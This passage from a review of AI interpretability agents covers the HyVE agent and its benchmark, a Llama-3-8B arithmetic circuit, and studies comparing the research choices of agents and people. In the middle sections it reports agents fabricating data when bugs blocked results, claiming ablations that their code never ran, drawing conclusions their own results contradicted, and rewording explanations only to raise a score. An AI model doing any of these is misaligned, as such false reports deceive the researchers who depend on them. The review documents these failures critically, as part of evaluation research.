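The scores are still useful for choosing between runs, since the quality of the groups varies a lot between them. On four of the five circuits, groups with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree better with the human groups. The relationship was strongest for IOI in GPT-2 small, where the Kendall rank correlation was 0.74, meaning that about 87% of pairs of runs were in the same order on both measures. For IOI in Pythia-160M the correlation was 0.03, so choosing the run with the highest score wouldn't help find the one closest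 to the published analysis.

A small distance can also be misleading. If neither head has much influence on the task, swapping them changes almost nothing, whatever each one does. The method uses only prompts from the task, so it can't detect that two heads behave differently on other prompts. This is reasonable for a measure of roles within one circuit, but it means the agent again gets no credit for its experiments on other kinds of sentences.

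The measure uses only the agent's final groups, not its descriptions. If the agent described the name movers as heads that count commas but still grouped them together, its score would be the same. Removing the human labels solves the problem of wrong labels, but the score would still be the same whether the agent tested five explanations, remembered the right one or sorted the heads by luck.

To measure how much the agent's choice of experiments helps, the team could give the one-shot labeller the results of those experiments instead of the standard set. Both sets would need to be the same size, and the labeller shouldn't be given the agent's hypotheses or reasons. If its descriptions then predicted the heads' behaviour on new sentences better than before, the improvement would be due to the agent's choice of experiments. The test would need a circuit that Claude's training data doesn't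 describe.

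## HyVE: one hypothesis at a time, tested by intervention

Haklay and colleagues could not fully separate Claude's reasoning from its recall, because the circuits they used came from published papers. HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), an agent released in June 2026, was tested mainly on small circuits that its designers could explain exactly and that are unlikely to appear in any model's training data. It tests one hypothesis at a time, unlike the agents that keep several open.

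### Circuits built from programs

The benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 circuits with 163 labelled components. Each circuit began as a short program in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do. A compiler turned the program into a transformer. InterpBench, an earlier benchmark, then retrained the transformer so that its weights look more like those of an ordinary model while each step of the program stays in a known place. The HyVE paper traced every component back to its line of the program, briefly described its role and gave it one of five tags.

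| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects a property of one token | MLP | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | Attention head | 32 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

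The tasks are simple, such as counting, sorting and matching, and the circuits have about two components on average. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* uses a running example in which the model outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Given c, x, a, it should output 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks.

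### The loop

HyVE receives the list of components in the circuit and a few examples of the task's inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. For each component, it first plans and runs some observations without intervening. It then writes one hypothesis, plans a causal experiment, writes the code, runs it and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. Its instructions are to prefer "refute" if the result is ambiguous.

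When HyVE refutes a hypothesis, it must identify the claim that failed. It then prompts the model to explain the failure and propose a new hypothesis that accounts for it. HyVE tries up to three hypotheses per component. If the third also fails, HyVE keeps it as a tentative explanation and moves on.

The printed planning prompt requires the model to state only what should appear "if the hypothesis is correct", although the paper describes the plan as also stating what would refute the hypothesis. The criteria for refuting it come in the next prompt, when the model writes and runs the code, so a model can follow the planning instructions without considering how its hypothesis might fail.

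### The "fraction of previous x" circuit

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, HyVE began with the MLP and compared its outputs for the letters "x", "a", "b" and "c". The output for "x" differed from the others by about 2.65, while those three differed from one another by only 0.04 to 0.07. HyVE hypothesized that the MLP detects whether a token is "x".

To test this hypothesis, HyVE replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for another letter, then did the reverse. The model's answers changed almost exactly as if the letter itself had changed, with effects of 0.97 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. HyVE correctly accepted the hypothesis.

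The patching experiment alone couldn't have established this, because swapping the MLP's outputs would have had the same effect if the MLP identified every letter instead of just marking "x". The observation ruled that out, because such an MLP would give clearly different outputs for a, b and c.

The attention head was harder to test. The paper gives the hypothesis that the head reads the marks from earlier positions and computes the running fraction. The plan was to replace the head's output with its average and measure how the damage varied with the true fraction. This would show that the head matters for the fraction, but not how the head computes it.

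The printed description of the head then got exactly that part wrong, claiming that it attends more to positions with an "x". It actually attends to all the positions equally, and for a simple average it has to. Suppose k of the n tokens so far are "x", each mark is 1 for "x" and 0 otherwise, and the head gives each "x" w times as much attention as any other letter. The average is then

wk / (wk + n − k)

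which equals the true fraction k/n when w is 1. For c, x, a, the correct answer at the third position is 1/3. If w were 3, the head would produce 3/5, and the circuit has no later component to correct it.

Reading the head's attention pattern would have answered the question, and HyVE has a tool for that. But the tool is part of the observation stage, and the test in the validation stage has to be an intervention. This rule is usually sensible, but here observation, which takes less work, was the better test because the open question was which tokens the head attends to, not whether the head matters.

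*Position* (2026) criticises human researchers for something similar. It argues that interpretability papers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, because an explanation can score well on validation measures even when the evidence doesn't single out the cause it names.

### What a single hypothesis gains and loses

Working on one hypothesis at a time keeps each experiment focused, and a refutation gives the model a specific result to respond to. The method is also fairly cheap. Running the whole benchmark cost about $148 with Claude, $77 with GPT-5.4 and $34 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even with Claude, each component cost around 90 cents, close to MAIA's cost per neuron.

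The main drawback of testing one hypothesis at a time is that HyVE has no rival hypothesis to design a test against. Human raters who later judged its plans gave full marks only to an intervention that "cleanly distinguishes the hypothesis from nearby alternatives". HyVE's prompts require an experiment whose expected result follows from the hypothesis, but they don't require an alternative hypothesis. A result such as "the model gets worse when I remove this head" follows from almost any hypothesis about a head that matters. Requiring one plausible rival, and a result that the two predict differently, would add a sentence to the plan and wouldn't require HyVE to investigate both.

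Preferring "refute" when a result is ambiguous makes up for some of this. This strict rule should catch a hypothesis that only half fits. It doesn't help when the result is clear but every reasonable hypothesis predicted it, as with the attention head. It could also make the model reject a mostly correct hypothesis because of one wrong detail, though the model can keep the rest of it in the next round.

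Keeping the third hypothesis after experiments have failed to support any of the three is harder to defend, because the last one isn't necessarily the best. SAIA handles this better by returning the conclusion that best fits its scores. HyVE has no comparable score, but it could still compare the three hypotheses against all the results before choosing.

HyVE's mistakes can also spread from one component to another, because its prompt lists the components it has already explained. This list is useful when a component depends on one explained earlier, but if the earlier explanation is wrong, it will influence the experiments HyVE plans for the later component.

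### Well-grounded hypotheses and weaker tests

The next table gives the average scores for four language models. A description scores 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. Two language models judged each description and each statement of the task, and the lower score counted. The last two columns come from human ratings of 17 components from ten of the circuits.

| Model | Correct tags | Description score | Correct tasks | Hypothesis grounding (out of 2) | Test plan (out of 2) |
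|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 1.94 | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 1.94 | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. Three of the tags apply only to MLPs and two only to attention heads, so calling every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would be right for 104 of the 163 components (64%), and Qwen does only slightly better. The description scores are more informative, and even the best models' descriptions are often wrong or incomplete.

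Grounding measures whether a hypothesis follows from what HyVE observed. For each of the three proprietary models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses were fully grounded and one was partly grounded. The HyVE paper concludes that writing hypotheses may not be the main bottleneck, and that failures more often come later, when HyVE tests the hypotheses.

That is probably true of hypotheses that ignore the evidence, which these models rarely write. But a hypothesis can follow from the observations and still be wrong, and a cautious summary of the observations will always be well grounded. The rating doesn't measure whether the model overlooked a less obvious explanation that fitted equally well, so an agent that tends to settle for the first reasonable idea could get full marks.

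The gap between grounding and test plans is also partly due to the scoring. One of the paper's authors rated the hypotheses, while two people rated the plans and the lower rating counted, which pulls the average down. The two raters didn't agree very closely (weighted kappa was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). GPT-5.4's lead is fairly believable because two language models rated all the plans and scored it well ahead, at 1.85, compared with 1.13 for Gemini and 1.00 for Claude. It's less clear how Gemini and Claude compare.

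The paper's spam example shows a weak plan. The circuit flags spam keywords in inputs such as "Hi, offer, free", and its first MLP checks each word separately. HyVE observed that the MLP was strongly active at every position and that a few neurons accounted for most of the activity. But it then hypothesized that the MLP combines information from earlier words to detect spam patterns tied to particular positions.

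The first half of that hypothesis has some support, since the MLP clearly does something important, but nothing in the observation suggests that it combines words. The plan was to patch the MLP's output at the spam words, replace one neuron's activation with its average, and see whether performance dropped. A drop would fit the hypothesis and the true explanation equally well. The plan tested whether the MLP matters, but not the claim about earlier words.

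A better test would leave "offer" in place, change the word before it from "Hi" to "free", and check whether the MLP's output at "offer" changes. The output should change if the MLP combines words, but not if it checks each word separately.

Some plans were worse. For a circuit that multiplies each number by the length of the list, HyVE hypothesized that an MLP applies a non-linear transformation to each token, and planned to ablate the three most active neurons and test another neuron for a causal effect. This wouldn't test the hypothesis, which would be hard to test anyway because nearly every MLP applies some non-linear transformation.

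### When the code fails

GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans but was the worst at running them. Only 52% of its code runs finished without an error, compared with 93% for Claude, 80% for Gemini and 62% for Qwen. The models passed arrays of the wrong shape, misused the helper functions, miscounted positions because of the extra token at the start of each input, and failed to store their output in the place HyVE reads it from.

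HyVE allows up to five attempts at running an experiment. If GPT-5.4's attempts failed independently, all five would fail only about 3% of the time. Yet GPT-5.4 left more hypotheses unresolved than Claude or Gemini, which the paper attributes to failed code. The errors presumably cluster, with the model repeating the same mistake on the experiments that are hardest to write. Ambitious plans need more complicated code, so an agent that learned to avoid errors might do so by choosing simpler and less informative tests.

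A script can run without errors and still be wrong. If it miscounts positions by one, it may report the effect of patching the wrong token, and HyVE could then reject a correct hypothesis because the expected effect is missing. Such a script still counts as a success, so Claude's 93% success rate is an upper limit on how often its code worked as intended.

The paper also finds that models that settle on a supported hypothesis more often tend to write better final explanations. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only four models. A model can reach a supported hypothesis quickly because the hypothesis is right or because the test was easy to pass. Both reasons may apply, since Claude settled its hypotheses most reliably and had the weakest plans of the three proprietary models.

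### The right answer without the experiment

The HyVE paper also tests Claude Code on 31 cases without imposing a workflow. Claude Code intervened causally in 15 of them and relied on observation in 12. In the other four, it worked out the task without loading the model. It still matched HyVE on task accuracy.

This is possible because the examples of inputs and outputs often reveal the task. If 2, 4, 6 becomes 6, 12, 18, the model might be tripling each number or multiplying it by the length of the list. A second example with four numbers would show which, without examining the model's internals. Skipping the experiments was an efficient way for the agent to identify the task, which is what it had been asked to do.

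HyVE can take the same shortcut. When it writes its final description of the task, it is instructed to follow the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. That's reasonable for getting the task right, but it means HyVE can explain every component wrongly and still describe the task correctly. Task accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an agent tested its hypotheses, or even that they were true.

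The component descriptions are harder to guess. Still, someone who knows that the task is a running fraction of "x", and that the circuit has an MLP followed by an attention head, could easily guess that the MLP marks each "x" and the head does the averaging. That guess would be correct and get full marks without being tested. On a circuit that worked in a less obvious way, guessing without testing would produce a wrong answer with no warning.

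A benchmark could detect this by including pairs of circuits that produce identical outputs for every input but compute them differently. For example, one could average the marks for "x", as this circuit does, and the other could count them and divide by the position. An agent that reasoned only from the examples would have no reason to explain the two circuits differently, so it would probably get at least one wrong.

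Another option would be to ask the agent to predict the result of an experiment it hasn't run. Suppose the input is c, x, a, and someone replaces the MLP's output at "a" with its output for "x". The third answer should change from 1/3 to 2/3. An agent that knew only the task couldn't predict this without also guessing correctly about the MLP.

The same issue affects agents that study larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that interpretability agents can rely entirely on a model's behaviour, and that current mechanistic tools, such as activation oracles, haven't clearly helped them. If the final score depends only on behaviour, an agent has little reason to choose an experiment on the model's internals.

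### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

The benchmark circuits are much tidier than those in ordinary language models, so HyVE was also tested on a circuit in Meta's 2024 model Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers in prompts such as "20+30+40=".

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, had already worked out its overall structure. They tested whether the model needs to add the first two numbers early, store the result at the second number, and add the third later, as one might guess. They stopped tokens from exchanging any information in the first 15 layers, then let the final token read from the others in just two layers, 15 and 16, after which it had to finish alone. The model still got 99.5% of the answers it had got right before. It evidently doesn't need the early addition, since the final token can collect all three numbers and add them there.

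That study didn't assign a role to each component, so the HyVE paper assigned roles to ten components, using 99 prompts that the model answers correctly. It deliberately included four that look involved but can be removed with almost no effect. In the table, A, B and C are the three numbers, and a label such as L16H21 means layer 16, head 21.

| Component | Role | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
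| L16H21 | Carries A to the final token | 19% |
| L15H13 | Carries B | 37% |
| L15H3 | Carries C | 75% |
| L15H31 | Backup for C | 98% |
| L16H1 | Second backup for C | No drop |
| Layer 20 MLP | Helps with the arithmetic, but doesn't write the answer | 74% |
| Layer 29 MLP | Points towards the answer, but redundant | 100% |
| Layer 31 MLP | Points towards the answer, but redundant | 99% |
| L26H3 | Points towards the answer, but redundant | 100% |
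| L28H18 | Points towards the answer, but redundant | 100% |

Three people rated the ten descriptions that HyVE produced with each model. With Claude, eight were correct and two partly correct. With GPT-5.4, six were correct, three partly correct and one wrong. With Gemini, one was correct, two were partly correct and seven were wrong.

Two of Claude's investigations show the loop working well. In one, HyVE proposed that L15H13 carries B to the final token, and predicted that removing it would reduce accuracy and produce errors close to A + C. The second prediction is much more useful because removing any important component should reduce accuracy, but only losing B should make the answer to 20+30+40 come out near 60. The paper's summary of the test reports a large drop in accuracy, which patching reversed, but doesn't mention whether the errors were close to A + C.

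HyVE first proposed that L16H1 was the main route for C. Removing the head had no effect, so HyVE rejected that hypothesis. It then proposed that L16H1 was a backup whose effect would appear only without L15H3 and L15H31, removed all three heads together, and found a further drop in accuracy. In the team's own measurements, removing L16H1 while the other two heads are suppressed also lowers accuracy, from 41% to 12%.

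Testing one hypothesis at a time worked as intended here. The failed test ruled out one explanation and suggested a better one, which led to a test that few people would otherwise run. This may have depended on the order of the investigations, though, because HyVE could propose removing the other two heads only once it had information about them.

Gemini's main mistake was to treat a signal that correlates with the answer as a cause of the answer. For example, under the logit lens, the correct answer is among the layer 31 MLP's five most likely tokens for 57% of the prompts, more than for any other MLP. But the model is almost as accurate without this MLP, which raises the scores of A, B, C and their partial sums nearly as much as it raises the answer's. Comparing the answer with those other numbers would have been enough to cast doubt on the idea that this MLP writes the answer, even before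 an intervention.

It's surprising that Gemini did so badly here after getting the highest description score on the benchmark. One possible reason is that every component in the benchmark contributes to its circuit, so it is usually safe to assume that a signal is used. HyVE's standard prompt also describes the listed components as having "been identified as causally relevant to the task". If the Llama prompt kept that sentence, it was misleading for four of the ten components. Claude and GPT-5.4 mostly weren't misled, but an agent that relied on the sentence would have had a reason to look for an important role where there was none. Running Gemini again without it would show how much of the failure was due to the prompt. One circuit with ten components is too small a test to conclude much about the models in general.

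*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026), a larger study, found a related weakness. It tested ten agent configurations on 20 tasks that involve finding features with sparse autoencoders. The agents came close to experts at finding features that separate a concept from similar controls, but were much worse at finding features that change what the model writes when someone adjusts them. They could design comparisons that ruled out false leads, but often misread the measurements.

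## Studies that compare the research choices of agents and people

Most comparisons between interpretability agents and people, including the one between MAIA and eight researchers, score only the finished explanation. Most evidence about research choices comes from interpretability researchers who have watched agents work and from controlled studies in other areas of machine learning.

### What interpretability researchers have seen agents do

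Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes several months of using agents in *You and Your Research Agent* (2025). Its main complaint is that agents are "biased toward optimism". When a bug blocked the real results, an agent might make up data and plot the trend it expected. Agents also called an F1 score of 0.5 (out of 1) "meaningful signal", or built a write-up around the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result. Some accepted 100% accuracy that came from an error in their own code.

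In most of these failures, the agents didn't question a favorable result. They also had trouble with unfavorable results, because they couldn't judge when to accept that an idea had failed and when to try a few more approaches.

Goodfire believes that agents leave many promising "rabbit holes" unexplored, but gives no examples of these. In its best example of an agent choosing what to study, researchers asked an agent to find interesting features in Evo 2, a model of DNA, that related to known biological concepts. One of the agent's picks was a feature for ribosomal RNA that human researchers had already reported in the Evo 2 preprint, so the agent evidently can pick a feature that experts consider worth publishing. But ribosomal RNA is very well known, and an agent that always chose obvious features might have picked it too.

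Whether a pattern seems obvious also depends on the observer's background knowledge. A machine-learning specialist might see nothing special in a model that reacts to TAA, TAG and TGA, while an agent would immediately recognise them as the three codons that end a protein. Goodfire's researchers were also impressed by the follow-up experiments that agents proposed. These observations are informal, with no counts and no comparison with human researchers.

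Parkhamchuk and Payne's *Automating interpretability with agents* follows one agent's choices more closely. On one feature of Gemma-2, the agent tested four theories in five rounds, then reworded its explanation 45 times for a 2% higher score without running another experiment. In several runs it found a correct explanation partway through and replaced it with a worse one.

The agent and the human experts also differed in what they investigated. About 15% of the features were best explained by the words they make more likely rather than by the text that activates them. The agent had a tool for amplifying a feature and watching what the model writes, but rarely used it because the scores didn't reward that kind of explanation. A human expert worked out that one such feature makes words related to applications more likely. That explanation scored 55%, while a one-shot label that described only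 the input scored 85.5%.

This is the closest interpretability research has come to comparing the choices of agents and people, but the two had different goals. The people wrote explanations to meet five quality criteria, while the agent could check its score as it worked. A person trying to raise the same score might also have ignored the tool.

### Conclusions that contradict the results

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) checked 30 interpretability projects against their code and data. Agents replicated published work in ten of the projects and tackled open-ended questions in another ten, and people did the remaining ten. A checking agent reran the code and filled in a checklist. Three of the paper's authors did the same by hand, one person per project, and agreed with the checking agent more than 80% of the time.

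Some agents drew conclusions that their own results contradicted. One agent, replicating the work on the Mary and John circuit, reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But a good circuit would retain close to 100% of the full model's preference for the correct name, and this one retained −4.2%, which means it slightly preferred the wrong name. Another agent claimed to have found the circuit that handles unanswerable questions, although removing it did less damage than removing random components (0.73 times as much).

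Both agents had run a test that refuted their hypothesis, so better experiments wouldn't have helped them. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes rely on conclusions they remember from published papers, which could explain the first case but is less likely to explain the second.

Other agents never ran the test they described. In his talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Chenhao Tan, a co-author of that study, says that some agents claimed to have done ablations that don't appear in their code, and that one agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on the agent's own list. Judging an agent's choice of experiments therefore requires reading its code as well as its report.

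The human projects had problems too. One lacked the code for two sets of experiments in its paper, and another included a notebook that wouldn't open. Overall, 80% of the 30 projects had at least one failure in coherence, which covers whether the claims fit the evidence, and over 90% had at least one in reproducibility.

Those rates don't show whether agents are worse than people, because they combine results for both. They are also probably too high, because a project failed an item if any of three automated runs failed it. If each run had a 5% chance of wrongly failing an item, at least one of three independent runs would do so about 14% of the time. A missing file is also a much less serious fault than ignoring a negative result.

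### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

The best controlled evidence about ideas comes from research on natural language processing. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si and colleagues (2024) collected 49 ideas from experts, 49 from a language model and 49 that an expert had selected from the model's output. They put all the ideas into the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing where they came from. The reviewers rated the model's ideas more novel than the experts' (5.64 versus 4.84 on a ten-point scale).

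For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers then each carried out one randomly assigned idea, and other researchers reviewed the finished projects blind. The table shows how the average ratings changed from the ideas to the finished projects, using figures collected in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

| Rating | Change for the model's ideas | Change for the experts' ideas |
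|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure. For effectiveness, the model's proposals averaged 6.00 and the experts' 4.83. After the ideas were carried out, the model's averaged 4.13 and the experts' 4.78, though that final difference wasn't statistically significant. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the method will work, and they evidently overestimated the model's methods.

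An explanation of a neuron could easily mislead readers in the same way. The consequences should be milder for an interpretability agent because it can test a hypothesis in minutes and drop it, as long as it takes the result into account. The ideas also came from a 2024 model, and newer models may do better.

### How varied the ideas are

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared the range of human and model ideas instead of their quality. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine language models read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the human and model ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method.

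Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the ideas were meant to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. The human motivations were about as varied as an even spread across six of the seven categories, while the models' motivations were about as varied as an even spread across between three and four.

The comparison probably makes a model look narrower than a comparison with one person would, because the human ideas came from thousands of teams. A single researcher's papers might also fall into three or four categories. The model was told to look for gaps across the supplied papers, which encourages ideas that connect them. But if one model is going to explain every component in a network, a whole research community is the right comparison, because no one else will try a different approach.

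### Agents and researchers on the same alignment problems

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 are closer to interpretability work, because the agents tested and revised their own ideas. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours.

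Since the researchers were only tuning known methods, this doesn't show whether agents or people have better ideas. More relevantly, the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. If the researchers had chosen the directions, they might well have skipped some that worked.

When the agents chose their own directions, they soon concentrated on a few approaches. A team whose members each started from a different direction kept a wider range of approaches and scored higher.

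In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The study appears on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. For each problem, five agents shared a literature survey and a leaderboard, and spent up to 48 hours training a small model and measuring the results. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 ideas for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours per idea, and the study team implemented and scored the ideas.

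The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner caution that this isn't a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by measurement noise, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

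The scoring particularly disadvantaged untested ideas, because a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark or if it noticeably damaged the model's general abilities. On three of the seven problems, every human idea scored zero. But an agent that scored zero could adjust its method and try again.

Anthropic's summary of the study makes the difference between agents and researchers look larger than it was. Its chart for deception shows agents closing 85% of the gap to a perfect score and researchers closing 20%. But the 20% is an average over six researchers, and Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. That idea would therefore have closed between 60% and 70% of the gap.

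The study also had language models score the novelty of the ideas from 1 to 100, where about 40 separates close variants of known work from less predictable ideas. The agents' winning methods scored 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, and the human ideas scored 36 and 41. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea used the same mechanism, training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure.

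Agents proposed less conventional methods when a judge rejected every proposal that wasn't surprising enough. The winning methods' novelty rose to 64 and 66, and they scored at least as well on the benchmarks as the original methods. In separate audits, the new method for power seeking did much better than the original, but the one for sycophancy did worse.

Without that rule, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. The shared leaderboard partly explains this, since copying the leader is a sensible way to raise a score. On jailbreaks, the team gave each of the five agents a different human idea to start from. This made the early proposals more varied, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods and the final scores were no better. By the second half of the runs, variety had fallen to about 0.4 bits, the same as if 92% of proposals belonged to one family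 of methods and the rest to another.

The jailbreak result seems to conflict with the earlier study, where different starting directions helped. It is better replicated, with seven runs per condition instead of one, but it covers only one problem. Variety probably matters more in interpretability than in either study. An agent trying to reduce sycophancy can stop at the first method that works well, since any such method will do. But several labels may fit a neuron's behaviour on the inputs tested so far, so an agent that stops at the first good label may choose the wrong one.

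### People follow obvious leads too

These findings don't show that people make better research choices than agents. Most of Wason's students first announced a wrong rule, and some published labels for attention heads don't hold up when checked. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda says it is "really, really easy to fool yourself when doing research" and recommends checking insights against an objective task. The novelty scores also suggest that experienced researchers' ideas are about as predictable as an agent's.

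People and language models both make obvious first guesses. Obvious explanations are often right, and testing them first is usually sensible.

The bigger difference between agents and people may be that copies of one model tend to overlook the same things, whereas researchers with different backgrounds can correct one another. The evidence for this is mixed. Goodfire reports that agents given the same open-ended question typically take different approaches, while Wen and colleagues found that their agents converged. Those agents may have converged because they spent days trying to improve a single score.

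### What a direct comparison would need

None of these studies recorded which hypotheses agents and people considered for the same components, or in what order. No published study seems to have done so.

A good test would use components that don't appear in the literature, so that neither the agents nor the people could remember the answer. Newly trained models with planted mechanisms would provide known answers, but the test should also include ordinary neurons, which are messier. The obvious explanation should be wrong for only some of the components, so that participants can't do well just by rejecting every first idea.

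Agents and people would get the same exemplars, the same tools and the same number of experiments, and both could revise their hypotheses. Before each experiment, they would write down every hypothesis they still considered possible and the result each one predicts. Listing the alternatives might itself improve people's choices, so a second group of agents and a second group of people should work without this record.

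Raters could then judge the records blind, after someone had put them into a uniform style and checked that the code ran the tests described. Besides asking raters how obvious a hypothesis is, the study could count how many other researchers name it as their first guess from the exemplars. If 15 out of 20 did, the hypothesis would be obvious. Repeating this with several language models would show what is obvious to them.

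Expected information gain could supplement the ratings of how diagnostic each test was, as long as the calculation included hypotheses from both agents and people. Suppose the combined list for the French feature was informal French, informal French about technology, and troubleshooting in any language, all equally likely. Testing another casual French text about a broken printer would provide no information, because all three hypotheses predict a response. Testing a casual French recipe would provide 0.92 bits, because only the first predicts a response. The combined list would also show when a participant left troubleshooting untested because they had never thought of it.

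A study could also have agents and people swap their lists of hypotheses. If agents explained components better when they started from people's hypotheses, their own hypotheses had been limiting their explanations. If they did no better, the problem would more likely be in how they choose tests or interpret the results.

A study comparing how often people and agents test a serious rival hypothesis would be affordable. If people did so in 70% of investigations and agents in 50%, the study would need about 93 investigations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 2.2 hours each, the average time that Bai and colleagues' reviewers spent on a project, the human investigations would take about 205 hours. They would cost about $31,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid their researchers. At the same rate, the 30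 human ideas in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study would have cost up to $36,000.
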